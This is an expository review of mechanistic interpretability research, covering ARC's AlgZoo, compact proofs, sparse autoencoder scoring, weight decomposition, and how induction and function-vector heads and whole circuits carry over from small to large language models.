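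Rules of this kind also take up a lot of space, and may well be larger than the model they describe. The training text has about 480 million tokens, so the table for each pattern length could have hundreds of millions of rows, while the model has 160 million parameters. Eldan and Li's models are even smaller, so they can't be storing the tables in full.

The small models do not seem to copy their stories from the training text. Eldan and Li cut 100 training stories short and had their models finish them, and most of the four- and five-word strings in the new endings appeared nowhere in the training text. They could not rule out that the models were reusing plot outlines with different details, because nobody has a good way to measure that.

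### Explaining one word at a time

Another way to settle the dispute is to look at how a story model arrives at a particular word. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) made this easier by building a readable model. Each of its five layers has 8,192 neurons and, at each token, sets all but the eight most active to zero. With so few active at once, each neuron tends to specialise. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of 100 neurons and used them to predict which new passages would activate each one. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

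Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues found 11 neurons that account for most of that probability. With all the other neurons switched off, "eat" kept 95% of its probability, and with only those 11 switched off, it kept 20%. Some of the 11 respond to "for", "something" and "to", some respond to a named character or to hunger, and later ones make verbs more likely, especially "eat". When the researchers forced the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. For 14 of the 15 other prompts they tried, 50 neurons or fewer were enough.

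"Hungry" is eight words before "eat", just too far back for Nguyen's rules to cover. The model's method is still a heuristic, roughly that a hungry character who is looking for something wants to eat. But the heuristic depends on hunger in general and on the presence of some named character, so it covers many sentences that a table would have to list separately.

This explains only a small part of the model, which has 40,960 neurons. The circuits also include only neurons, so they leave out how attention brings the information about hunger to the end of the sentence. Ordinary models are also messier. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a normal MLP block to imitate their sparse one, each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the sparse block's neurons.

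Story models may also be too simple to contain the most interesting mechanisms. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) predicts that models trained on TinyStories will contain only simple circuits, because the stories have a small vocabulary and plain grammar.

### If GPT-4 is a collection of heuristics

One commenter in the thread suspected that transformers are vast piles of heuristics that gradient descent found and tuned, except on tasks like modular arithmetic, where a neat algorithm exists and there is enough data to find it. The commenter guessed that converting a TinyStories model into an ordinary program would produce tens to hundreds of megabytes of spaghetti code, and thought that understanding even a representative sample of it would be fascinating.

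A model with 28 million parameters takes up 56 to 112 megabytes, depending on how precisely a computer stores each number. By this guess, the code would be no shorter than the weights. It would still be an improvement over the weights if each line had a condition a person could read, such as "if a character is hungry". But it wouldn't be the short sketch Bushnaq asked for, and he could not have written it himself.

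Whether the heuristics in a story model would help explain GPT-4 depends on how general they are. A rule that a girl who can't have a dog asks for a cat is useful in one story, but thousands of stories could use the broader rule that a character who wants either of two things, and can't have one, will go for the other. GPT-4 could well use that rule too. Eldan and Li describe it as reasoning by elimination, and at that level there isn't much difference between a heuristic and a principle. Nguyen similarly speculates that large models may apply rules about categories of words where his own rules use particular words. He thinks the best models go well beyond his rules, since nobody could write a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics by looking up strings of words. In his tests, though, going from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters clearly improved the models' predictions but barely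 changed how often a simple rule matched them.

One of Eldan and Li's experiments suggests that some of what small models learn is fairly general. They trained a model on stories with various combinations of instructions, but never with a summary and a list of required words together. In the example they give, the model followed both when it was given that combination. A researcher could similarly test whether reasoning by elimination generalizes by replacing the cat and dog with a kite and a drum, then checking whether the model still gets the answer right and uses the same neurons.

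To find out how many of a model's heuristics are this general, someone would have to explain far more than a few predictions. Huang and colleagues turned trained transformers back into short programs, but only for models that each perform a single synthetic task. They think a language model might contain a separate sub-program for each of its many tasks, but they haven't tested this. The commenter who is a parent recommended starting with a story model of three or four layers, so that there is at least one layer between the first and the last. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues have since taken apart the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026), but it was trained on a broad mixture of text rather than on stories.

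## How completely small models have been explained

Researchers have explained only a handful of the predictions that story models make, and the models' size may be the reason. The third premise, that people can explain a toy machine completely, should therefore be tested on much smaller networks. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment mathematically, published a collection of such networks called *AlgZoo*. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, so even the largest is only a third the size of microgpt. Each does one simple job, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

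### What a full explanation has to achieve

Training selects a network because it performs well, so ARC thinks an explanation should account for how well it performs. Someone with the explanation should be able to deduce an estimate of the network's accuracy from its structure and weights. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate. Researchers usually estimate accuracy by running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers. If a network is right 95% of the time, testing it on 10,000 inputs will typically give a figure within about 0.2 percentage points of the truth, but it won't explain why the network is right that often.

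A mechanistic estimate can be useless too. If a network has to choose among ten positions, one could estimate without looking at any weights that it will be right 10% of the time. ARC therefore grades these estimates in two ways. It checks whether an estimate is at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. It also uses surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation relies on or leaves over:

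total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) gives the example of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that seems to output TRUE whatever the inputs are. Without any explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total for all 256 possible inputs is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. But an OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the surprise of each result falls to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The total, including the 1 bit for the explanation, falls to about 107 bits.

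The bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. Checking this requires 23 yes-or-no observations, including one about the last gate, so the explanation takes 23 bits. It leaves no remaining surprise, because a statement or its negation is always true and the output therefore has to be TRUE.

ARC says that someone fully understands a network when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. There is then no reason to expect a better explanation. In principle, this standard also settles the argument about story models. A collection of lookup tables is a good enough explanation if no other has a lower total.

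### Ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC analyses in detail reads two numbers, one after the other, and has to find the second-largest, which is simply the smaller of the two. It is a recurrent network, which means that it has a few neurons and updates them after each number:

new h = ReLU(W·h + u·x), scores = V·h.

Here *h* lists the values of the neurons, *x* is the number just read, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. With two neurons, *u* has two entries and *W* and *V* have four each, which makes ten parameters.

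After analysing the trained network, ARC's researchers set the ten weights by hand to make a perfect version, in which every weight is 1 or −1. Once this version has read both numbers, *x₀* and *x₁*, its two neurons have the values

A = ReLU(x₁ − x₀), B = ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

The score for the first position is A − B and the score for the second is B − A. Given 3 and 5, A is 2 and B is 0, so the first position, which holds the smaller number, gets the higher score.

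The trained network's weights have the same signs but less tidy sizes. The difference between its two scores is always *a₀x₀ − a₁x₁*, where both coefficients are positive, but the coefficients change as neurons switch on and off. This divides the possible inputs into six regions. In four of them the two numbers are never equal, and the network is right as long as the appropriate coefficient is the larger one. The other two regions contain the near-ties, where the coefficients have to match. They match to about one part in 2,048, so the network goes wrong only when the two numbers are extremely close. From this ARC calculated an error rate of about

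1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000,

which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to get an equally precise figure.

For the surprise accounting, ARC counted what it had to check. The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four in *W* was larger than 1, took 14 bits. Finding the larger coefficient in four regions took 4 bits. Two matches to one part in 2,048, each an 11-bit coincidence, added 22, for a total of 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly equals the amount of optimisation, because training probably had to make those coefficients match, though that is more a judgement than a calculation. Still, the explanation is about as complete as anyone could ask, because it correctly predicts how often the network fails and on which inputs.

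### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC no longer thought it was enough to check every region separately, since the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps and each check adds to the surprise. The researchers instead used approximate symmetries among the weights to handle many regions at once. Their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, and the analysis let them build an improved network by hand that is right 99.99% of the time. They are less sure than before that their understanding is complete.

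The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. It has far too many regions to check, so ARC looked for features instead. Two of the neurons track the largest number so far. One holds the maximum of everything before the latest number, and the other holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. After the inputs 0.3, 1.2, 0.7 and 1.9, the first is about 1.2 and the second about 0.7.

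Three more neurons build on this pair. One holds the difference between the overall maximum and the latest number. The other two hold the same difference with one recent number left out of the maximum. Such features are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, in which case the maximum drops to the second-largest.

ARC used this idea to build another network by hand. It has 22 neurons, computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn, and is right 99% of the time, almost four percentage points more often than the trained network. The researchers still could not explain the trained network. It has only 16 neurons, so it cannot be an exact copy of their design, and they found no match in the design for most of those neurons. They described five of the 16, but only approximately, and had no way to deal with the errors. Most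 of the other 11 are densely connected to the rest.

ARC's experience suggests that writing a talking program by hand, even a good one, wouldn't make it easy to explain a trained model that talks using a different method.

ARC has challenged other researchers to produce a mechanistic estimate for this network that is as good as sampling for the same amount of computation. Two LessWrong readers made some progress. One found that the values of four neurons closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. The other found that setting every input except the two largest to zero makes the network 100% accurate. The network also seems to encode its answer differently depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest.

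Someone pointed out in reply that an estimate would require deducing such patterns from the weights, not just observing them. The second reader then worked out that the network reduces to ordinary linear algebra once one knows which neurons are active at each step, but wasn't sure that this was what ARC had asked for.

ARC argues that fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a large language model, which can easily do the same tasks. This is reasonable if understanding means accounting for every error. Bushnaq asked only for the principle. But premise 3 includes the word "completely", and by ARC's standard it already fails for a network with 432 parameters.

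### Explanations as proofs

A stricter test is to turn the explanation into a mathematical proof that the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for small transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Each has one attention head, no MLP block and, going by its dimensions, 8,320 parameters. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starts, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

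The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input is 40, 40, 40 and 41, the 41 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention, more than the three 40s combined.

The simplest proof runs a network on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. This establishes the exact accuracy but takes some 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A shorter proof relies on the fact that attention computes a weighted average. A mixture of smaller numbers can't distort the head's output more than the worst of them would if it were repeated, so checking inputs with at most three different numbers is enough. This proof takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95%. Gross and colleagues also wrote proofs that use everything they knew about the head. These take only about 2 million operations,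 but the best of them guarantees 70%.

The guarantee weakens because a proof has to allow for the worst case. The explanation "attend to larger numbers and copy them" ignores many small entries in the weight matrices, and a proof based on it must assume that these entries combine in the most harmful way. In one attempt, the researchers simplified three matrices separately. The worst-case error for the product of the matrices was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing. The researchers suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why the small errors in a network don't accumulate into a large one.

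When a simplification was closer to what the network did, proofs of the same length gave stronger guarantees. The length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee can therefore be used to grade an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a method for assessing any explanation of a network's mechanism, however it was found.

In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (AXRP, 2025), Gross says one can think of interpretability as compressing explanations of large models. A reply to Bushnaq's original note drew on the same work to argue that people who worry about the length of explanations should compare an explanation with a record of every operation the network performs on all its training text, instead of with the list of the network's weights. The weights of one of Gross's transformers would fit in a short booklet, but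 the full record would be as long as the brute-force proof.

The reply applied this to the 17th-century scholar as well. If he already accepts that two metal plates close together can produce a spark, and that gasoline ignites and expands, a frame-by-frame description of the moving Corolla would eventually convince him that it can move. His remaining problem would be fitting it all into his head. For a neural network, the accepted facts are additions and multiplications. The reply seems right about what needs compressing, although Bushnaq could fairly answer that fitting it into his head was what he wanted help with.

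ARC considers proofs too strict for large networks and prefers "heuristic explanations", which assume that anything unexplained has no structure until somebody finds some. Mathematicians reason like this when they estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which nobody has proved. ARC produced such an explanation for Gross's transformers, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven guarantees were. However, an overlooked pattern could make such an estimate wrong.

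Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, hopes to find such explanations by gradient descent. In *Returning to ARC*, he notes that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves random mathematics problems, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Even success might not satisfy Bushnaq, because an optimiser could find an explanation that predicts a model's accuracy very well but that no person can follow. ARC concedes that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its approach.

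### How to score an explanation of a talking model

Nobody has a proof or a good mechanistic estimate for a model that talks. Researchers instead replace part of the model's internal activity with the version their explanation gives and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

The explained version often comes from a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is an auxiliary network that rewrites the vector at one layer as a combination of a few features out of a very large number. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used the version

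z = TopK(W₁(x − b)), x̂ = W₂z + b.

Here *x* is the model's vector, *z* contains a strength for every feature, and TopK sets all but the *k* largest strengths to zero. The second step turns the remaining features back into a vector, *x̂*, which training makes as close to *x* as possible. Gao and colleagues had access to GPT-4's internals because they worked at OpenAI, and they trained an SAE with 16 million features on a layer five-sixths of the way through the model.

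Many papers report how well an SAE does as "loss recovered". This compares the model's loss with the SAE in place to its original loss and to its loss when the researchers delete the layer's activity altogether:

loss recovered = (L(deleted) − L(explained)) / (L(deleted) − L(original)).

A commenter in a later LessWrong discussion gave some plausible losses: 13 with the activity deleted, 3 with the explained version and 2 for the original. These give a score of 10/11, or 91%, even though the explained version predicts much worse than the original. A loss of 2 corresponds to a choice among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3 to a choice among about 20. The score is high only because the baseline is so bad. Deleting the activity makes the model worse than one that ignores its input and assigns equal probability to 100,000 tokens, which would have a loss of 11.5.

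Bushnaq began the discussion in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* by complaining that most people outside the field don't realise how badly SAEs do. He pointed out that raising the loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than raising it from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements are the hardest to get. An SAE could miss most of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit.

Compute recovered is a more demanding score. It is the share of the model's training computation that would be enough to train a model with the same loss as the explained version. OpenAI's curve for GPT-4, L(C) = aCᵇ + c, shows why the share falls so quickly. Solving it for the computation gives

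compute recovered = ((L(explained) − c) / (L(original) − c))^(1/b).

If *b* were −0.05, an explained version whose loss above the minimum *c* was 12% higher than the original's would score only 10%.

Gao and colleagues reported both scores for their GPT-4 SAE, which recovered 98.2% of the loss but only about 10% of the compute. Replacing a single layer's activity with the SAE's 16 million features made GPT-4 predict text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. Bushnaq knew of no better score at the time and guessed that most SAEs would get between 1% and 10%. Replacing several layers at once, which tracing a whole computation would require, could well lower the score further.

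Larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct a language model's activity more accurately, but larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same accuracy. Gao and colleagues also fit their results much better when they assumed that some error would remain however large the SAE became. They suggest that part of GPT-4's activity may have a different kind of structure from the kind SAEs capture, or no structure at all.

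Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that anybody understood the features. Bushnaq notes that listing the value of every neuron reproduces a model's activity perfectly. A description of a feature can also score well when it is too broad. In an example that Gao and colleagues take from earlier work, a feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the description "active on the word stop" got a high score because the scoring method gave little weight to false alarms.

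### Taking the weights apart

Bushnaq doubts that any list of features could properly describe a layer's activity. He imagines a model that represents a thousand animals using fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits detect elephants, while others detect anything large. If a researcher describes the activity in terms of animals, the circuit for size appears to have a thousand separate connections, and if the researcher uses attributes instead, the elephant circuit appears to have fifty. He suggests starting with the circuits, by splitting up the weights.

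He and his colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, published such a method in May 2026, the one they used on the four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They begin by writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Bushnaq and colleagues define each piece as two lists of numbers, *V* and *U*. *V* specifies a pattern in the incoming vector, and *U* specifies what to add to the output, in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. A leftover term contains whatever the pieces don't account for, and training keeps it small.

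A second network then estimates, for every token, how important each piece is to the model's prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching off a piece with an importance of 0, or turning it down to any level, should not affect the output. A piece with an importance of 1 must stay fully on. Training penalises the decomposition for marking many pieces as important and for using the same pieces too often, so each piece tends to become specialised.

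To check the importance estimates, the researchers turn down the supposedly unimportant pieces and compare the predictions with the original model's. They choose some of the levels at random. They also use gradient descent in reverse to search for the combination that changes the predictions most. This adversarial search is meant to stop the method from creating a separate piece for every passage in the training text and marking only that piece as important for that passage. Such a decomposition would reproduce the model's output on those passages but reveal nothing about how the model works.

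The method produced 9,972 pieces that the model uses at least occasionally. On average, 205 of them matter for any one token. When a language model was shown examples where a piece was active and one where it wasn't, it could usually pick out the inactive one. It did about as well with the features that rival methods find. Some pieces are easy to describe. One responds to the word "it", and another to words such as "and" and "but".

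How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on which of them the researchers leave on:

| Pieces left on | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces turned down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

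The 82% comes from using nearly all of the original weights, so it is not a score for an explanation. It does show how sensitive the measure is, since a rise of 0.01 in loss corresponds to almost a fifth less compute. The relevant scores, between 8% and 27%, compare well with the 10% for GPT-4, especially as Bushnaq and colleagues replaced four layers and Gao and colleagues only one. But the small model is tiny next to GPT-4, and the two groups calculated the score differently. Bushnaq and colleagues checked how far into its own training the model had reached the same loss, which is probably more generous than comparing it with a separate model trained as efficiently as possible.

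The decomposition fails when the adversarial search runs long enough to find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that matter a great deal. The researchers measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. After 20 steps it was 0.8, and the damaged model could still produce text that was not entirely nonsense. After 160 steps it was 25, and after 320 it was 40, so the predictions were almost unrelated to the original ones.

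### The princess and her crown

One example shows why this failure matters. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the fewest pieces that would produce this prediction with everything else switched off, and found six. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female from one word to the next. The other two respond to "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six on, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. They also work with "lady" in place of "princess".

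This explanation is incomplete, though it would look complete to most people. When the researchers searched for the most damaging way to turn the other pieces partly back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six pieces can produce the word, but they don't suppress the rest of the model, which would otherwise favour different words. When the researchers required the explanation to hold up under such a search, it grew to 150 pieces, and even then the probability fell to 0.443. They traced the two main pathways through the 150 pieces and did not try to understand the rest.

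Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research that identifies circuits by switching everything else off. It could affect the finding about the 11 neurons behind the story model's "eat", which nobody tested against partial combinations. Those neurons may be only a small part of the computation, even if they are the most important part.

The model also closes brackets, so it can be compared with the hand-built machines. Given "< u , v", it predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547, a prediction that involves 158 pieces. Attention in the second and third layers carries information about the opening bracket forward, and some of the second layer's output helps the third layer locate that information. A ten-line program closed every bracket perfectly in the four-word language. The trained model has to handle many kinds of bracket, and the possibility that "<" means "less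 than", but its method is still far more intricate than the task would suggest.

### What the decomposition leaves out

Bushnaq and colleagues tested their understanding by editing the model. They found a piece that becomes active on the first character of an emoticon and changed what it adds to the output, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but it had more side effects than conventional retraining on 947 examples, which achieved the same result. They admit that they picked an easy case, because the model has several pieces that deal almost exclusively with emoticons.

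They also say they haven't explained the whole model. Their diagrams show how strongly one piece influenced another on a particular sentence, but not the rule behind that influence, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagrams alone. A full explanation would be an algorithm that someone could run in place of the model. To produce one, the researchers would have to work out how the pieces interact inside the neurons. The decomposition also omits the table of codes for the 50,277 tokens, which accounts for more than half of the 67 million parameters.

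The description is also not much shorter than the weights it covers. Each piece of an attention matrix contains 1,536 numbers and each piece of an MLP matrix 3,840, so the live pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. The account of a single prediction is shorter, because the 205 pieces that matter for an average token contain fewer than 800,000 numbers. By the standard proposed in the reply to Bushnaq's note, that account is the right thing to compress, although the compressed version predicts text noticeably worse.

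Bushnaq and colleagues want to apply the method to larger models, but they expect to need more efficient computation, a better adversarial search and better estimates of importance. They traced the pathways in their examples by hand and hope to automate this. They also don't know how much adversarial robustness to require. If they require too little, explanations of separate sentences won't combine into an explanation of the model, but if they require too much, the search could exploit random interference between pieces and rule out good explanations.

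### Describing one weight at a time

A more direct approach is to ask what each weight does. This is usually hopeless because ordinary networks store more features than they have dimensions (called superposition), so a single weight takes part in many unrelated computations. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried it on two models trained so that 98% or 99% of their weights were zero, and on two ordinary "dense" models for comparison.

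Their program sets one weight to zero and records where in a text the model's predictions change most. It gives these passages to a language model, which writes a short condition in Python, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*", to describe when the weight matters. The program then tests the condition by switching the weight back on only where the condition holds. If *L₀* is the model's normal loss, *L₋* its loss without the weight, and *L(f)* its loss with the weight on only where condition *f* holds, then

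recovery = 1 − (L(f) − L₀) / (L₋ − L₀).

A good condition has a recovery near 1. To exclude conditions that are too broad, the program also switches the weight on only where the condition fails, which should recover almost nothing. It rejects any condition that holds for more than half of the text. For each weight, it tries about 100 conditions and keeps the best.

Trying so many conditions makes it easy to find one that fits by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the winners again on new text. These are the percentages of nonzero weights that passed:

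| Model | Original text | New text | Reliably, over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on SimpleStories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on SimpleStories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia with 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

On the original text, the Pythia model appears to be about a third as interpretable as the best sparse model. Under the strictest test, almost all of that apparent interpretability disappears. Other researchers who describe parts of a model automatically may also be overestimating how good their descriptions are if they test them on a single sample of text.

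The sparse models do better, and their weights can be surprisingly specific. One neuron in the Python model appears to detect numbers in general, but the conditions for its nine input weights distinguish between one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Weights with a larger effect on the loss are also more likely to have a reliable description, so a larger share of a sparse model's important weights passed than the table suggests. The method probably also misses some simple roles, since a Python condition about nearby words can't express something like "this phrase refers to a person".

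But a condition specifies only when a weight matters, not what the weight does then. Someone who knew that a certain weight matters at the words "import" and "from" would not know which predictions it makes more likely there, or why the model needs it. Even a reliable condition for every weight would not be enough to write a program that talks.

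## Circuits found in small models and looked for in large ones

Researchers have fully explained only tiny networks, but they have explained parts of much larger ones. They can start testing the fourth premise, that large models work by the same mechanisms as small ones, by identifying a circuit in a small model and checking whether a large model contains it too. The best-known circuit studied this way copies text from earlier in a passage.

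### How an induction head copies

Researchers at Anthropic found that two-layer transformers with no MLP blocks contain a pair of attention heads that predict the next word by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what followed it. If a story introduces a character named Zog Pim and "Zog" comes up again later, the heads predict "Pim", as a reader would. A table of word pairs from the training text couldn't provide this prediction if neither name appeared there.

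Take the text "Zog Pim slept Zog" and treat it as four tokens. In the first layer, a head at each position attends to the token before it and adds a record of that token to the vector:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Zog | Pim | slept | Zog |
| Record of the previous token | none | Zog | Pim | slept |

A head in the second layer, called the induction head, then uses these records. At position 4 its query contains the current token, "Zog", and its keys contain the records. Only the record at position 2 matches, so the head attends there. The value at that position contains the token "Pim", and the head's output raises the score of "Pim". A standard one-layer model can't have an induction head, because the first head must add its records before the second head can use them.

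*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared, and make the model more likely to predict that token next. Since the tokens are random, the model could not have learned the answer from its training text.

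More than one mechanism can pass this test. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second one, in which the earlier head copies a position instead of a token. In the example, it would find the first "Zog" and copy its position, 1, and the induction head would then attend to the next position and make the same prediction. This illustrates Russo's objection to Steel that matching results do not establish a matching mechanism. Someone who finds induction heads in two models by this test would still need to look inside them to learn whether they work alike.

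### Evidence that weakens with size

Language models usually predict the 500th token of a text better than the 50th, because they have more context. Olsson and colleagues call this in-context learning and propose that induction heads account for most of it in models of any size. They studied 34 transformers, the largest with about 13 billion parameters, and measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th.

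In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 is like choosing among 10 equally likely tokens instead of 15. Induction heads formed in the same short period, after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. During this period, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

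Because two things can develop together without one causing the other, Olsson and colleagues also ran experiments to test for cause. They changed the architecture to let each key include some of the previous token's key, which allows a single layer to do the work of both heads. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement they had lacked. They also removed heads from small trained models. In attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

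They had no such removals for their full-scale models. Their own ratings of the evidence get weaker from left to right:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

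For large models, the evidence came from timing, with only about 15 snapshots of each model's training, and from examples. One head in a 40-layer model passed the random-token test and also seemed to help with translation. As the model produced a German sentence, the head attended to the matching words in the English and French versions, moving back and forth where the word order differed. Another head handled lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type.

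Olsson and colleagues could not work out from the weights how these heads recognise similar things. They suspect that the heads match abstract features, while simpler induction heads match exact tokens. They argue that a shared mechanism is the simplest explanation for why their measurements look so alike in small and large models. But they caution against extrapolating to models many orders of magnitude larger, and suggest that above some size other heads could account for more of the improvement.

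### Which heads learn from examples

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that something like this does happen, at least for what most people mean by in-context learning. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a capable model answers "Lima". Literal copying would fail here because the last token is a colon, and "Paris" and "Tokyo" followed the earlier colons.

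Another kind of head seems better suited to the task. Researchers can average a head's output over many prompts that name capitals, then insert this average into a prompt whose answers they have shuffled. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head must carry information about the task of naming capitals. The inserted average is a function vector, and Yin and Steinhardt call the heads that contribute most to it function-vector heads.

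One study compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model ten examples of a task and one question, then measured how accuracy fell as they removed heads. The two kinds of head are mostly distinct. In seven of the models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap. But heads that score high on one test tend to score fairly high on the other, so removing induction heads usually removes some function-vector ability too.

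Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the best function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little damage as removing heads at random. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the best induction heads did serious damage, and the gap widened as models grew. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

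Most of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues' findings comes from the choice of measure. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads did matter more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though less clearly in the largest ones. So the earlier work was not wrong about what it measured, but it doesn't follow that induction heads explain how a large model picks up a task from examples.

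The two mechanisms may be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads begin as induction heads and gradually change, while no head was seen to change in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning to copy helps a model learn the more abstract method, although some function-vector heads were never induction heads.

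These results make the fourth premise harder to state. Large models contain induction heads, as small ones do. But someone who had completely explained the smallest model would be badly wrong about the largest if they assumed that each mechanism was as important there as in the smallest.

### Whole circuits at different sizes

Induction heads can also form part of larger circuits. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should answer "Mary". Researchers first worked out how GPT-2 small does this, and the method has three steps:

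1. Some heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. Other heads use this to steer attention away from "John" at the end of the sentence.
3. "Name-mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for this circuit and three others in the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The other three circuits were for choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". For models up to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of a model's performance when they disrupted everything else. They repeated this at many points over 300 billion tokens of training.

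Individual heads kept changing roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped after 30 billion. Another head, which helped find the next item in a sequence, lost this role late in training just as a head in another layer took it up, yet the model's performance hardly changed.

The method for finding the right name was much more stable. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the expected kinds of head. This dependence generally stayed above 50% from when the circuit formed to the end of training, and it was similarly high in the larger models. Each kind of head also tended to appear after about the same amount of training in models of every size. Larger models tended to use larger circuits, though, with a correlation between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

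The circuits still differed in some ways. The 160-million-parameter model lacked one kind of head that detects repeated names, while the larger ones had it. Heads that lower the score of words already in the text had worked against the right answer in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they helped by lowering the score of the wrong name. The three steps stayed the same, while some of the heads carrying them out were replaced or added. A researcher who knew the steps would know what to look for in each model, but would have to work out again which head does what.

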